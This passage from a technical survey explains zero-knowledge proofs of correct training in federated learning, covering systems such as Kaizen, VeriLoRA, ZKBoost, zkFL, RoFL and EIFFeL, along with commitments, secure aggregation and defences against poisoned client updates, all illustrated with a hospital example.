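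The most important difference is that Kaizen gives the server one short proof of the whole run, while zkDL's proof and the time to verify it grow with the number of steps. Kaizen's 15 to 22 minutes include a recursive check that zkDL does not perform. A hospital that trains for 20 steps and reports to a server with ample computing power may prefer zkDL. Kaizen makes more sense if many people have to check the result, or if the verifier has little computing power.

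Hyrax needs no trusted setup, so hospitals that distrust each other do not have to agree on someone to generate the keys. Garg and colleagues use proofs based on hash functions, which also need no trusted setup but are much longer. Some of the most compact systems use KZG, a kind of polynomial commitment that needs a trusted setup. One of them, *ZKTorch* (2025), splits a model into basic operations, produces many small proofs, and then merges them.

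ZKTorch merges proofs with an accumulation scheme. The prover uses a random combination to merge two pending checks into one, much as in the 7-and-4 example, and the verifier completes only the last check. Recursion can then take much less computation, because the prover doesn't have to fully check every earlier proof inside the next one. ZKTorch applies the scheme to running finished models rather than training them, but it would also suit training, since training steps repeat the same operations.

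### Fine-tuning large language models

The networks in zkDL and Kaizen are tiny by today's standards. The largest increase in model size since then has come from proving fine-tuning, in which a client adapts an existing language model to its own data. *VeriLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proved fine-tuning steps for models with up to 13 billion parameters, over a thousand times as many as Kaizen's VGG-11 has.

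VeriLoRA relies on low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. Suppose a weight matrix has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights. LoRA adds to it the product of a 4,096 × 8 matrix and an 8 × 4,096 matrix. It trains only these two smaller matrices, which together have 65,536 weights, or 0.4% as many as the original matrix. In each layer of the model, VeriLoRA adds such a pair only to the matrix that computes the values for the attention mechanism.

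This makes the proof faster to produce in two ways. The client has to prove new values only for the small matrices, so the update takes less than 0.2 seconds to prove. The client also does not need gradients for the frozen weights, which removes one of the three large matrix products that a layer normally requires. But the signal still has to pass forward through the whole model and the gradient back through its layers, and these two passes account for almost all of the proving time.

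For one step on one text, using an Nvidia A100 graphics processor, Liao and colleagues report:

| Model | Proving | Making the commitments | Size of commitments | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2, 3 billion parameters | 122 s | 156 s | 136 MB | 1.9 s |
| OPT, 13 billion parameters | 249 s | 554 s | 233 MB | 3.7 s |

Without a proof, a step with the smaller model took 0.89 seconds. Liao and colleagues' measurements imply that proving slows this model by a factor of about 140, or 310 with the commitments, though they describe the slowdown as about three orders of magnitude. The proof handles the model one layer at a time, so it never needs more than the processor's 80 GB of memory, even though the layers add up to several thousand gigabytes.

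The time needed to prove a long training run depends on whether the client has to repeat the commitments at each step. The published paper attributes the commitment time to the model's weights. Most of those are frozen, so the client could commit to them once and reuse the result. The preprint, *VeriLoRA* (2025), attributes the same measurements to intermediate values, which change at every step. Proving 1,000 steps with the 13-billion-parameter model would take about three days if the client could reuse the commitments and about nine if it had to repeat them. VeriLoRA does not use recursion, so each step has its own proof. Several processors could therefore share the proving, but the server would have to check 1,000 proofs, which would take about an hour.

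*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* describes a system that combines LoRA with recursion. The paper reports that proving takes 17 to 31 seconds per step on texts of 2,048 tokens, and that the final proof is 4 to 6 MB and takes under 200 milliseconds to check. This would be a large improvement on both VeriLoRA and Kaizen. However, the figures deserve some caution because the paper spends long passages on unrelated subjects such as eavesdropping through Wi-Fi.

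Proving that a large language model was trained from scratch as specified is much further away. Liang and colleagues consider it impractical to prove every backward pass at that scale, so their system instead proves how well a finished model performs on test data. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, however, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose that a developer commit to every step but prove only those that an auditor selects. They estimate that a working prototype is about three years away. They argue that existing systems can prove a single sample or step but cannot efficiently prove a full run. Their comparison omits Kaizen, which proves a full run, but only for small networks and very slowly.

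Once a client has proved its training, it can use the final commitment in other proofs. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system, ZkAudit, that works this way. The model's owner first proves that the committed weights came from training on the committed data. Auditors can later request the result of any function of the data or the weights, and the owner proves that the result is correct. A hospital could then answer a regulator's question about its data without proving the training again.

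### Checking finished trees instead of repeating the training

Hospitals and banks hold much of their data in tables, where boosted decision trees often outperform neural networks. A tree sorts patients by a series of questions, such as whether they had more than two earlier admissions, and the endpoint, or leaf, that a patient reaches adds a number to their score. XGBoost trains the trees one after another, and each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones.

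Repeating this process inside a proof would be expensive. XGBoost builds each tree from the top and divides the records into smaller groups at every question. The proof must not reveal which record goes where, and hiding that takes a lot of computation. *ZKBoost*, the first proof of training for XGBoost, avoids this by starting from the finished trees:

1. It checks the starting score, which depends only on the share of positive cases. If 3 of 4 patients were readmitted, the score is ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1.
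2. It runs each record through all the trees, noting which leaf the record reaches in each tree and its score after each one.
3. For each tree, it adds up the gradients of the records in each leaf, then combines these totals upwards to get the totals at every question.
4. It checks that the number in each leaf follows from the totals, and that no other question would have separated the records better.

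These checks succeed only if the training algorithm would have produced exactly the same trees. Since the second step supplies the scores that each tree started from, the client can prove the trees in parallel, even though XGBoost had to build them in order. Gradient descent that stops after a fixed number of steps has no similar shortcut, because the resulting weights don't satisfy any simple condition that a verifier could check directly.

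No other system proves full XGBoost training, so ZKBoost tests a simpler version for random forests, which combine trees trained independently, against an earlier system called Sparrow. The simpler version is 3 to 6 times faster. ZKBoost is also more secure because it has stricter range checks and hides each tree's shape, which earlier proofs for trees could reveal. It hides the shape by putting dummy values in place of removed questions.

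ZKBoost does not support everything that production software does. For example, it divides each feature's values into ranges of equal width, while XGBoost users often choose ranges that reflect how the data are distributed. The client and the verifier also have to run the proof together. The method they use, based on shared random numbers, is fast but, like Confidential-DPproof, normally convinces only the verifier taking part. The same checks work with any general-purpose proof system, so the client could instead produce a proof that anyone can check, though this would probably take more computation.

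A federation would also need a different way to combine the hospitals' trees. Federated averaging works because every client's model has the same arrangement of weights, but one hospital's tree may split on age where another's splits on earlier admissions, and the two have no meaningful average. The hospitals could instead take turns adding trees to a shared model. Each would then have to prove that its new trees correct the existing trees' errors on its own registered records.

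## Joining the proof to private aggregation

A training proof covers the update inside the client's commitment, $c_U$, but under secure aggregation the server adds up masked numbers. Unless the protocol ties the masked number to the commitment, a client can train honestly, prove it and then submit a different update. Clinic C could commit to its true value, −6, and attach a valid proof, but then mask 30 instead and send 91. The server would see a valid proof and a random-looking number, as it would from an honest client.

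### Tying the masked number to the commitment

The usual link is a commitment that anyone can add to another without opening either. Pedersen commitments have this property. Everyone agrees on two public numbers, $g$ and $h$, and a client commits to $u$ by picking a random $s$ and publishing $g^u h^s$. Multiplying two such commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their contents.

Suppose $g$ = 2 and $h$ = 3, and we keep only remainders after division by 23, as in the Schnorr example. One client commits to 2 with the random number 1, which gives 2² × 3 = 12. Another commits to 3 with the random number 4, which gives 2³ × 3⁴ = 648, with remainder 4. Multiplying the two commitments gives 12 × 4 = 48, with remainder 2. Committing to the sum of the values, 2 + 3 = 5, with the sum of the random numbers, 1 + 4 = 5, also gives 2.

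The server can therefore check a whole round at once. The clients send their random numbers through a second masked sum, so the server learns both totals and can test whether they open the product of the commitments. If the second client enters 4 instead of 3, the total is 6, and the test gives 4 instead of 2. This check takes little computation, but it reveals only that somebody cheated, so one saboteur could spoil every round without being identified.

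To find the culprit, the server has to check each client separately. Clinic C's two masks add up to 61 on the hundred-hour clock. The clinic commits to both 61 and its update, 94, and proves that they add up to the 55 it sent. ACORN, one of the systems that Rizzini and colleagues review, attaches a proof of this kind to every masked update.

But the clinic could also lie about its mask. If it commits to 97 instead of 61, then 94 + 97 leaves 91, the same number it sent when it entered 30. The server can multiply all the mask commitments and check that the product is a commitment to 0. This again reveals that someone cheated, but not who. The server can identify the clinic only if the proof also has to show that the clinic's masks come from the secrets it agreed with the others.

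The training proof can be linked to the aggregation only if the masked sum wraps around at the same large prime as the Pedersen commitments. The proof also has to use the same commitment as the aggregation, or the client has to prove that both commitments contain the same update.

Instead of masking their updates, clients can encrypt them in a way that lets the server add the encrypted values. The training proof then covers the encryption too. Clients can also let the server see their updates and hide them only from everyone else.

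| What the server receives | Link to the proved update | Who could read a single update |
|---|---|---|
| Masked numbers | Commitments to the update and the masks | The server, with enough colluding clients |
| Encrypted numbers | A proof that covers the encryption | The key holders, if enough of them collude |
| The update itself | The server opens the public commitment | The server |

### Dropouts and rejected clients

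Rejecting a client keeps the masks from cancelling, just as a lost connection does. If clinic C's proof fails and the server discards its 55, the masked numbers from A and B add up to 57 instead of the true sum, 18. A and B then have to help reconstruct the masks they shared with C. In the protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues, each client also adds a second mask, which still protects C's update as long as nobody releases the shares of that mask.

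The server must never obtain the sum both with and without the rejected client. The sum is 12 with C and 18 without it, so the difference reveals C's value of −6. A dishonest server could try to get both sums by declaring a valid proof invalid halfway through a round. The clients therefore have to agree on one list of admitted clients before they help to unmask anything, and refuse a second request. If anyone can verify the proofs, the clients can also check whether a rejection was justified.

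The list must not be too short either, because the sum over one client is that client's update. In George and colleagues' admission procedure, the server discards duplicates, checks that each message refers to the current round, model and rules, and then verifies the proof. If too few clients remain, it aborts the round.

A federation can avoid most repairs by collecting the proofs first and letting only the admitted clients mask their updates, but every round then has to wait for the slowest prover.

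Encrypted updates are easier to leave out because they contain no masks that depend on other clients. George and colleagues tested an encrypted version with five clients. Each client took 2.5 seconds to make its encrypted update and proof, and aggregation took 31 seconds. However, the proof only limits the size of the update. The round can continue if a client is missing, but it stops if any of the three helpers who hold parts of the key is missing, because decryption needs all of them.

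### Three systems that prove local training

Xing, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Practical Federated Learning on Blockchain*, designed the system that Rizzini and colleagues call zkPPFL. They assume "lazy but curious" clients, who would like the reward without the work and would read other clients' data if they could. The client splits the training computation into small circuits and proves each with Groth16, a SNARK that has very short proofs but needs a trusted setup for every circuit. The output of one circuit is the input of the next, and the client uses a protocol similar to Schnorr's to prove that the two match without revealing them. Several machines can prove the circuits at once.

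For the aggregation, Xing and colleagues arrange the clients in a ring. Client $i$ agrees on a secret $s_i$ with the next client and submits

$$x_i' = x_i + s_i - s_{i-1}$$

in encrypted form. Each secret appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so all of them cancel in the sum. A smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, does the adding. Each client needs only two secrets, however many clients take part. But if both neighbours of a client pass their secrets to whoever holds the decryption key, they expose its update. The protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues withstands much larger groups of colluders. The basic ring also has no procedure for recovering the secrets of a client that drops out.

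Even the largest demonstration only trained a small neural network to identify iris species, using 75 flowers and 1,200 iterations. Each flower in each iteration needed its own piece of proof, for a total of 90,000 pieces. Rizzini and colleagues list 90 seconds for proving and 26 seconds for checking, but it is not entirely clear how much of the run these times cover. If they apply to each piece, a single machine would need about 94 days to prove the training and 27 days to check it. Xing and colleagues report a running time of under a minute in parallel execution, which presumably does not cover the whole run either.

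*Federify* (Keshavarzkalhori, Pérez-Solà and colleagues, 2023) avoids long training runs by using a Gaussian naive Bayes classifier, which needs no gradient descent. The classifier stores the mean and spread of each feature in each class, which is 24 numbers for four features and three classes. Training consists of calculating these numbers from the records, so a single Groth16 proof can cover both the training and the encryption of the result.

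The encryption uses points on an elliptic curve, which can be added together and multiplied by whole numbers. Starting from a public point $G$, each key holder $k$ picks a secret number $s_k$ and publishes $s_kG$. These points add up to the joint public key $P$. To encrypt a value that the point $M$ represents, a client picks a random $r$ and sends

$$(R, C) = (rG,\; M + rP)$$

Adding the pairs from all clients gives an encryption of the sum of their points. Each key holder then subtracts $s_kR$ from the second part, and after the last subtraction only the sum remains.

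The key holders also give each other shares of their secrets. If one stops cooperating, a set number of the others can reconstruct its secret and finish the decryption. The same number of key holders could also conspire to decrypt one client's model. Unless they do, the records and local models stay hidden from everyone, and the public sees only the final classifier.

Federify replaces the server with a smart contract on Ethereum, a public blockchain. The contract checks the proofs and adds the encrypted models. Checking one client's training proof uses over 0.9 million gas, Ethereum's unit of computation. When Keshavarzkalhori and colleagues wrote, a block could hold 30 million gas, enough for at most 33 such checks.

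Falafel, by Bontekoe and colleagues, is the only one of the three aimed at deep neural networks. It proves the clients' training steps and the server's update of the shared model, while its trusted auditor certifies the data. An outsider can therefore check the process from data set to finished model without seeing the data or the intermediate local models.

Falafel uses a commit-and-prove design, in which each part of the process has a separate proof and the proofs refer to shared commitments. A federation could replace the component that proves one operation without redesigning the rest. For LeNet, an early image network that usually has about 60,000 parameters, proving one round took roughly 150 seconds and produced a 70 kB proof. Bontekoe and colleagues report that earlier systems take about as long but produce proofs 10 to 15 times as large. Falafel also avoids computing the challenges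 with hash functions designed to require little computation inside a proof, which cryptographers have studied less than conventional ones.

A hospital could easily spend 150 seconds per round on a proof. But LeNet is less than a hundredth the size of the networks in zkDL and Kaizen, though those systems do not cover the server's part.

### Why the server needs a proof

As the county hospital feared, the server can spoil the result even if every client proves its training. It could also add clients that do not exist. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *zkFL*, have the server prove its sum:

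1. Each client trains, makes a Pedersen commitment to its update and signs it. It sends the server the update, the random number, the commitment and the signature.
2. The server adds the updates and multiplies the commitments.
3. It proves that each commitment contains the update it used, that the new model is their sum, and that each signature belongs to the right client.
4. The clients check the proof before they start the next round.

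The updates and random numbers are the witness, so other clients cannot see them, but the server can. zkFL does not protect against a server that tries to reconstruct the clients' data, and it does not prove that the clients trained as specified.

Rizzini and colleagues list these costs for a round with 32 clients, on an Nvidia T4 graphics processor:

| Network | Proving | Checking | Extra upload per client | Proof size |
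|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 15 min | 7.5 min | 44 MB | 299 KB |
| ResNet-50 | 55 min | 27 min | 491 MB | 628 KB |

At these speeds, proving and checking would add almost six days to 100 rounds with ResNet-50. Checking is slow for a SNARK, probably because the time grows with the size of the public statement, which includes all clients' commitments. Wang and colleagues therefore also propose a version in which blockchain operators check the proof for the clients.

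For a plain sum, the clients hardly need a SNARK. If the server published the total of the random numbers along with the new model, each client could multiply the commitments and check the result, as in the example with 2 and 3. The SNARK is more useful to outsiders, who can use it to check the sum without learning the model.

As with signed records, someone reliable has to decide whose keys count, or the server can register a hundred of its own.

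### Proving that the server rejected the right updates

A plain sum includes every admitted update, even if the client trained correctly on poisoned data. Many federations would rather discard outliers, but a server with that power could discard a rival's update and call it an outlier. Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, have the server prove that it applied an agreed rule:

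1. Each client scales its update to length 1. It publishes signed commitments to every entry and to the original length, and gives the server the values inside.
2. The server adds the scaled updates and compares each with the total. The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and −1 for the opposite one.
3. For each client, the server commits to a hidden bit, which is 1 if the similarity reaches a public threshold and 0 if not.
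4. It multiplies each scaled update by its bit and its original length, adds the results, and divides by the number of accepted clients. It opens only this average.

The server proves every step. Cosine similarity normally involves a division and a square root, so the proof compares squares instead. If $\bar w$ is the total, $w_i$ a scaled update and $\tau$ the threshold, the conditions are

$$\langle \bar w, w_i\rangle^2 \ge \tau^2\,\lVert \bar w\rVert^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \langle \bar w, w_i\rangle \ge 0$$

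Nobody but the server learns who failed the test, or even how many did. This makes it harder for attackers to find out how far they can go without failing. It also means the county hospital could fail every round without knowing, and so could not object.

The server cannot ignore a submission without being detected. Before checking the proof, the verifier collects all validly signed commitments published before the round's deadline, and the proof fails if it leaves any out. The signatures and proofs also depend on the round number.

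Even when applied correctly, the rule can reject an honest update and accept a poisoned one. In the clinic example, the changes to (*w*, *b*) are (0.4, 0.2) for A, (0.7, 0.3) for B and (−0.6, −0.2) for C. A and B have similarities of about 0.99 and C has −0.98, so the server would discard the update from C, an honest clinic whose patient went home early. If C instead changes the stay to 8 days, its update becomes (3, 1), which points in much the same direction as the others, and all three similarities exceed 0.99. The server then accepts the poisoned update at full size, because it restores the original length.

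Three clients are too few for a fair test, but the rule did well in larger experiments. Lesaignoux and colleagues ran six kinds of attack on three data sets with 20 or 30 clients. With the rule, accuracy was on average 2.7 percentage points lower than without an attack. The drop was 2.8 points with the median of the updates and 1.8 points with the group's earlier method, which is impractical to prove.

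Making and checking the proofs took minutes at the scales tested, and the proofs were hundreds of megabytes. Most of that grows with the number of clients times the number of parameters. As in zkFL, the server sees all the updates, and the clients prove nothing about their training. They could add a training proof for the committed values, but it would also have to cover the scaling.

### Continuing before the proofs arrive

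Proofs can take longer than training, so *ZK-HybridFL* (Taherpour and Wang, 2026) lets the federation continue without waiting for them. A client broadcasts its update and a hash of it, starts the next training step, and makes the proof in the background. The hash prevents the client from changing the update in the meantime. If the proof fails, the others can challenge the update, but only after a grace period, by default two epochs (here, rounds of training). A committee of trusted members then votes, and removes the update if more than two thirds agree.

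Taherpour and Wang acknowledge that an invalid update may enter the ledger in one epoch and be revoked only several epochs later. By then honest clients may have trained on shared models that contain it, and revoking the update does not undo that training. An attacker also risks little, because the system fines clients that wrongly dispute an update but not those that submit an invalid one.

Two epochs may not be enough for even an honest client to finish its proof. The largest network tested has 1.3 million parameters, and its proof took 76 seconds on an A100 graphics processor and 665 seconds on an ordinary one. In the simulated image task, a whole round took about 8 seconds. A federation can extend the grace period, but unproved updates then stay in place for longer.

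Late proofs are hard to combine with private aggregation, because a server that has only the sum of the updates cannot subtract a bad one without first unmasking it. Otherwise, the server would have to return to the last model from before the bad update and repeat the rounds since then. In ZK-HybridFL, the local models are public, so other participants can identify a bad one and leave it out.

ZK-HybridFL's core proof also covers inference rather than training. The client proves that its model gives the stated outputs and loss on a private batch of ten test examples, which the client chooses itself. The proof doesn't show how the client obtained the model.

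### What a blockchain adds

Most of these systems use a blockchain in one of two roles that Rizzini and colleagues distinguish. In the passive role, it stores commitments and models so that people can inspect them later. In the active role, smart contracts check the proofs and reject updates whose proofs fail.

In either role, everyone reads the same record, so the server cannot show the university hospital one model and the county hospital another. An auditor can also find out years later which updates the server admitted. With smart contracts, members do not have to trust any single member to do the checking.

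A blockchain does not make the data genuine, as Lee, Heiss and colleagues point out in *End-to-End Verifiable Decentralized Federated Learning* (2024). It does not provide privacy either, since everyone can read a public chain and clients must still encrypt or commit to whatever they post. It also cannot show whether ten accounts belong to ten hospitals or to one, and Rizzini and colleagues find that none of the 13 systems they examine fully solves this problem. ZK-HybridFL still depends on its trusted committee to settle disputes and generate the proof keys.

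Storage is another limit. Based on zkFL's figures, 32 clients training ResNet-50 would produce almost 16 GB of extra uploads per round, far too much for a public chain. A system can post a 32-byte hash on the chain and store the uploads themselves elsewhere, but someone must then keep those files available.

Hospitals that know each other can keep the shared record more cheaply than on a public blockchain. Rizzini and colleagues accept any authenticated log that nobody can rewrite, and each hospital could keep its own copy. Lesaignoux and colleagues consider a broadcast channel sufficient if the clients know each other and audit the server together. A public blockchain is worth its fees mainly when the members cannot agree on who should keep the log, or when strangers need to check it.

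## Proving less: limits on the update or tests of the model

Proving every training step can take a client hours or days, so a federation may accept a proof about the outcome instead. The client can prove that its update is small, that its model passes a test, or that the model is close to the best one for its data. These proofs take less computation because they don't cover each training step, but a client may be able to produce them without training as specified.

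### Proving that an update is small

A limit on size is the most common form of what Rizzini and colleagues call update admissibility. The usual measure is the Euclidean length, or L2 norm. For an update with entries $u_1, \dots, u_d$ and a limit $B$, the client proves that

$$u_1^2 + u_2^2 + \dots + u_d^2 \le B^2$$

In the clinic example, the changes to (*w*, *b*), in tenths, are (4, 2) for clinic A, (7, 3) for B and (−6, −2) for C. Their squares add up to 20, 58 and 40. Clinic C's poisoned update is (30, 10), and its squares add up to 1000. If the limit is 10, the squares may add up to at most 100, so the honest updates pass and the poisoned one fails.

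This check alone is not enough in a finite field, where numbers wrap around. If they wrap around at 307, 1000 becomes 79, and the poisoned update would pass. The client must also prove that the sum did not wrap around, which it can do by showing that every entry lies between −10 and 10. Two squares then add up to at most 200, which is below 307. The 30 in the poisoned update fails this new check.

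A model with a million parameters needs a million of these range checks, which account for much of the work. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) attaches the checks to commitments that the server can add without opening, so the checks work with secure aggregation that uses masks. It uses Bulletproofs, a proof system whose proof length grows only logarithmically with the number of checks.

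*PINE* (Rothblum, Omri and colleagues, 2023) avoids most of the range checks but needs two servers that do not collude. The client splits each entry into two random shares and sends one to each server. Earlier systems of this kind made the client share every binary digit separately, which added more than 1,500% to the upload. PINE instead multiplies each entry by a random −1, 0 or 1 and adds up the results. An honest update nearly always gives a small total, while an update large enough to wrap around is likely to give a large one. For clinic B's (7, 3), the total is always between −10 and 10. For the poisoned (30, 10), it is at least 20 in size unless the first multiplier is 0, and PINE repeats the test with fresh multipliers to catch such cases. Only the totals need range checks. The extra traffic is 22% for an update with 10,000 entries and about 0.5% for one with a million.

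### When a client fails the check

RoFL and the basic version of ACORN can detect an invalid contribution but cannot remove it from the sum, so the server must abandon the round. *EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) points out that an attacker can then stop all training by submitting one invalid update per round.

EIFFeL removes bad updates by having the clients check each other. Each client splits its update and its proof into shares for the other clients, using a method that tolerates some false shares. For example, to share the number 4, a client picks a random line with the value 4 at position 0, such as 4 + 3*x*, and gives its values at positions 1 to 5 (7, 10, 13, 16 and 19) to five other clients, one each. A single share reveals nothing about the 4. If one client reports 11 instead of 10, the other four points still lie on a line, so the server can spot the false share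 and recover the right value.

The clients use their shares to check the proof together, then add up only the shares of valid updates. EIFFeL can enforce any public rule expressible as additions and multiplications, and it protects privacy even if the server breaks the protocol. With 100 clients, 10% of them sending poisoned updates, it trained a digit classifier to the same accuracy as an unpoisoned federation in 2.4 seconds per round. But each client's work grows with the square of the number of clients. The error correction also works only if fewer than a third of the clients cheat, so it would not protect a federation of three hospitals against even one dishonest member.

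*Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025) reduces the work and the number of messages. Each client encrypts its update under its own key. The server adds the encrypted updates to get an encryption of their sum under the sum of the keys. A sampled committee of clients then helps the server add the keys, which are much shorter than the updates. Each client proves that it encrypted and shared its values correctly and that its update is within the limit. These steps are mostly additions and multiplications by public numbers, so the proofs take little computation.

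Ma and colleagues compare the systems for a sum over *n* clients whose updates have *ℓ* entries. *C* is the size of Armadillo's committee, and the formulas leave out constant factors.

| System | Privacy against the server | Rounds of messages | Work per client | After a failed check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIFFeL | Even if it breaks the protocol | 4 | *ℓn*² | Removes the update |
| RoFL | Unproven if it breaks the protocol | 6 | *ℓ* log *n* | Abandons the round |
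| ACORN, basic | Unproven if it breaks the protocol | 7 | *ℓ* log *n* | Abandons the round |
| ACORN, robust | If it follows the protocol | 6 + log *n* | *ℓ* log *n* + log² *n* | Removes the update |
| Armadillo | If it follows the protocol | 3 | *ℓ* + *C*, or *n* + *C* on the committee | Removes the update |

The server has to wait for slow clients in every message round, so the number of rounds matters. With 1,000 clients, the robust version of ACORN needs 9 to 13 rounds. Armadillo computes a sum up to 8.9 times as fast, although its clients do about 1.6 times as much computation. Its parameters are set for at most 5% dishonest clients, and a single dishonest hospital would exceed that limit in any federation with fewer than 20 members. These systems therefore suit large groups of phones better, which could not produce a full proof of training anyway.

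### What a size limit stops

Size limits work well against attackers who rely on large updates. Lycklama and colleagues tested an attacker who controlled one client in a single round. By scaling up the client's update, the attacker planted one backdoor that made a digit classifier label sevens as ones, and another that made an image classifier label green cars as birds. A limit on the update's L2 norm prevented both, even when the attacker adapted to it. An attacker who controlled one client in every round, with no limit in place, kept the digit backdoor working more than 95% of the time. A tighter limit stopped this attack too, with hardly any loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs.

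The limits were much less effective against backdoors that targeted rare inputs, such as European-style sevens or one airline's aircraft. Few honest clients have examples of these, so their updates do little to correct the error, and the attacker can succeed with small updates. Lycklama and colleagues attribute this to models having to memorise rare cases. A limit strict enough to block these backdoors would probably also stop honest clients from teaching the model about unusual patients.

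A client can also stay within the limit without training. Clinic C could invent the update (9, 4), whose squares add up to 97, and prove that it is small enough. The shared slope would then be 1.675 instead of 1.3. A size limit caps the damage one client can do in a round, but it cannot show that the client used any data.

### Testing the client's model

To catch invented updates, a federation can ask for evidence that the client's model works. In Veri-CS-FL, which Wang and colleagues propose in *Zero-Knowledge Federated Learning*, the server trains a benchmark model on its own small, clean data set and sends the model to the clients. Each client trains its own model, publishes a hash of it, and proves that it correctly calculated the cosine similarity between its model and the benchmark. The server ranks the clients and collects models only from the best, so the others don't have to upload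 theirs.

Veri-CS-FL prevents clients from lying about their similarity, but they receive the benchmark before they have to finalize their own models. A free-rider could therefore skip training, submit the benchmark itself, and get a perfect similarity of 1. Wang and colleagues assume that all clients train honestly and leave the guarantee to a separate proof of training.

*Zero-Knowledge Proof-Based Consensus for Blockchain-Secured Federated Learning* (Fu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) has each client prove how accurate its model is on a test set supplied by whoever publishes the training task. The participants check the proofs in order, starting with the highest accuracy, and the first client with a valid proof leads the round. The leader checks the remaining proofs, discards models below a threshold and averages the rest, so it has to see the other clients' models. In the experiments, the system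 withstood attacks when a third of the clients were malicious.

### Rules about loss, forgetting and personalisation

A federation can also test a model on the client's own registered records. PoCoFL, the framework by George and colleagues, can express a full proof of training, but the policies they tested prove only chosen properties of the result. In the simplest policy, the client proves that its model's loss on the committed data is below an agreed threshold.

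Another policy limits forgetting. A model that learns to recognise a new disease may get worse at recognising earlier ones, because training changes parameters that the earlier diseases depended on. The client therefore keeps a private copy of its last accepted model, $\theta^{\text{ref}}$, and a number $F_j$ for each parameter that measures how much the model's predictions depended on it. It then proves that its new model $\theta$ satisfies

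$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_j F_j\,(\theta_j - \theta^{\text{ref}}_j)^2 \le \tau$$

where $\lambda$ and $\tau$ are public settings. Take $\lambda$ = 2 and two parameters that both change by 0.5. If the first has an $F$ of 10 and the second an $F$ of 0.1, they contribute 2.5 and 0.025 to the total. A plain size limit would treat the two changes alike.

The personalisation policy is for hospitals with different kinds of patients. Each hospital keeps a private model that fits its own patients but stays near the shared one, and derives its update from it. The hospital proves that it calculated the update correctly and that the gradient at the private model is almost zero, so further training would hardly improve that model.

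George and colleagues measured the cost of proofs on 28 × 28 images of digits, using a cloud machine with 32 virtual processors:

| Policy | Client's proof | Checking one client | Server's proof of aggregation | Size of the client's evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 80 s | 0.9 s | 121 s | 42 KiB |
| Forgetting | 542 s | 3.9 s | 569 s | 2.1 MiB |
| Personalisation | 640 s | 3.9 s | 524 s | 2.1 MiB |

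These figures are high for a partial check, since each client's proof covers only four images, or two for personalisation. Falafel took roughly 150 seconds to prove a whole round of training for LeNet. The networks and machines differ, but the comparison shows that a weaker statement is not always faster to prove. George and colleagues used a general-purpose tool, EZKL, and expect to make their proofs more efficient by removing repeated inputs and reusing commitments.

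Simulations without proofs also tested whether the policies protect the model. In two of 100 rounds, 20 of the 100 clients replaced their models with one that always predicts the digit 0. Enforcing the loss policy raised the shared model's final accuracy from 33.1% to 49.4%. The forgetting policy raised final accuracy on the first of four tasks from 18.8% to 32.9%. But it lowered accuracy on the newest task from 28.5% to 21.4%, because a model that must retain earlier tasks has less freedom to learn new ones. Personalised models reached 90.5% accuracy with enforcement and 83.7% without it.

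This is modest evidence. A model that always predicts 0 is easy to catch, and George and colleagues chose the thresholds by repeated experiments. An accuracy of 49.4% is also very low for handwritten digits, for which Confidential-DPproof certified a model with 98% accuracy. The results show that enforcing a sensible rule can help, but they don't show how well the rules would work against a careful attacker.

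### Who should choose the test data

A client that chooses the test data can choose easy examples. Registering the data in advance does not fully prevent this. Clinic A could register its invented patient, whose stay the starting model predicts exactly, then return the model unchanged and prove a loss of zero.

A test set from the server prevents this, but a client that knows the examples in advance can train on them. Its model may then score well on the test but badly on everyone else's patients. The client therefore has to commit to its model before it learns which examples the test uses, and the federation needs new examples every round.

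The choice of test examples also affects honest clients. A test set of adult patients could exclude the children's hospital, whose model is valuable because its patients are different. If the server chooses alone, it can favour hospitals whose data resembles its own. The hospitals could instead agree on a large pool of test records that covers all their populations, and draw from it with joint randomness after everyone has committed. Somebody would have to provide those records and keep them secret until the draw, and the clients would see real patients' data unless the records were synthetic or public.

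### Committing to the model before the test

Liang and colleagues build the right order into zkLLMPoT, their system for large language models:

1. The auditor fixes the measure, for example how well the model predicts the next word, and the range of acceptable results.
2. The client commits to the model's weights.
3. The auditor chooses test texts and sends them to the client.
4. The client runs the model on the texts and proves the result without revealing the weights.

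The proof covers only a forward pass, so the work needed to produce it does not depend on how long the client trained. For a text of 512 tokens, proving took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The auditor can check the proof in less than half a second. By comparison, VeriLoRA took 249 seconds to prove a single fine-tuning step of a 13-billion-parameter model, not counting the commitments.

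The 131 seconds is an estimate. Liang and colleagues timed the main operations separately on artificial inputs, added up the results, and estimated some of the times for larger models from measurements at other sizes. The figure also excludes the time to commit to the weights, which is 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters, or about half an hour for the largest model. A company that publishes one model commits to its weights once. A client in a federation has new weights in every round and would have to commit to them again, unless it changes only a small part of the model, as in LoRA.

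The acceptable range also needs care, because a free-rider can return the shared model, which will probably do reasonably well on any fair test. Liang and colleagues therefore let the client prove an improvement over an earlier committed model. But local training may improve a model on some texts and harm it on others, so an honest client could pass or fail depending on which texts the auditor picked. Liang and colleagues cite work in which further training on biomedical text reduced a model's loss on such text from 1.32 to 0.99, while adaptation of this kind raised the loss on the original kind of text from 1.19 to 1.63.

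### Proving that the model is close to the best one

*Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) also avoids proving each step, but it keeps the link to the training data. Its method applies to convex losses, which have no separate valleys where training could get stuck. It lets a client prove that its model is close to the best possible one, even if nobody knows exactly what the best one is.

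Suppose clinic A fits a single weight *w* to its patient, who had 2 earlier admissions and stayed 3 days. The loss is half the squared error plus a penalty that discourages large weights:

$$L(w) = \tfrac12(2w-3)^2 + \tfrac12 w^2$$

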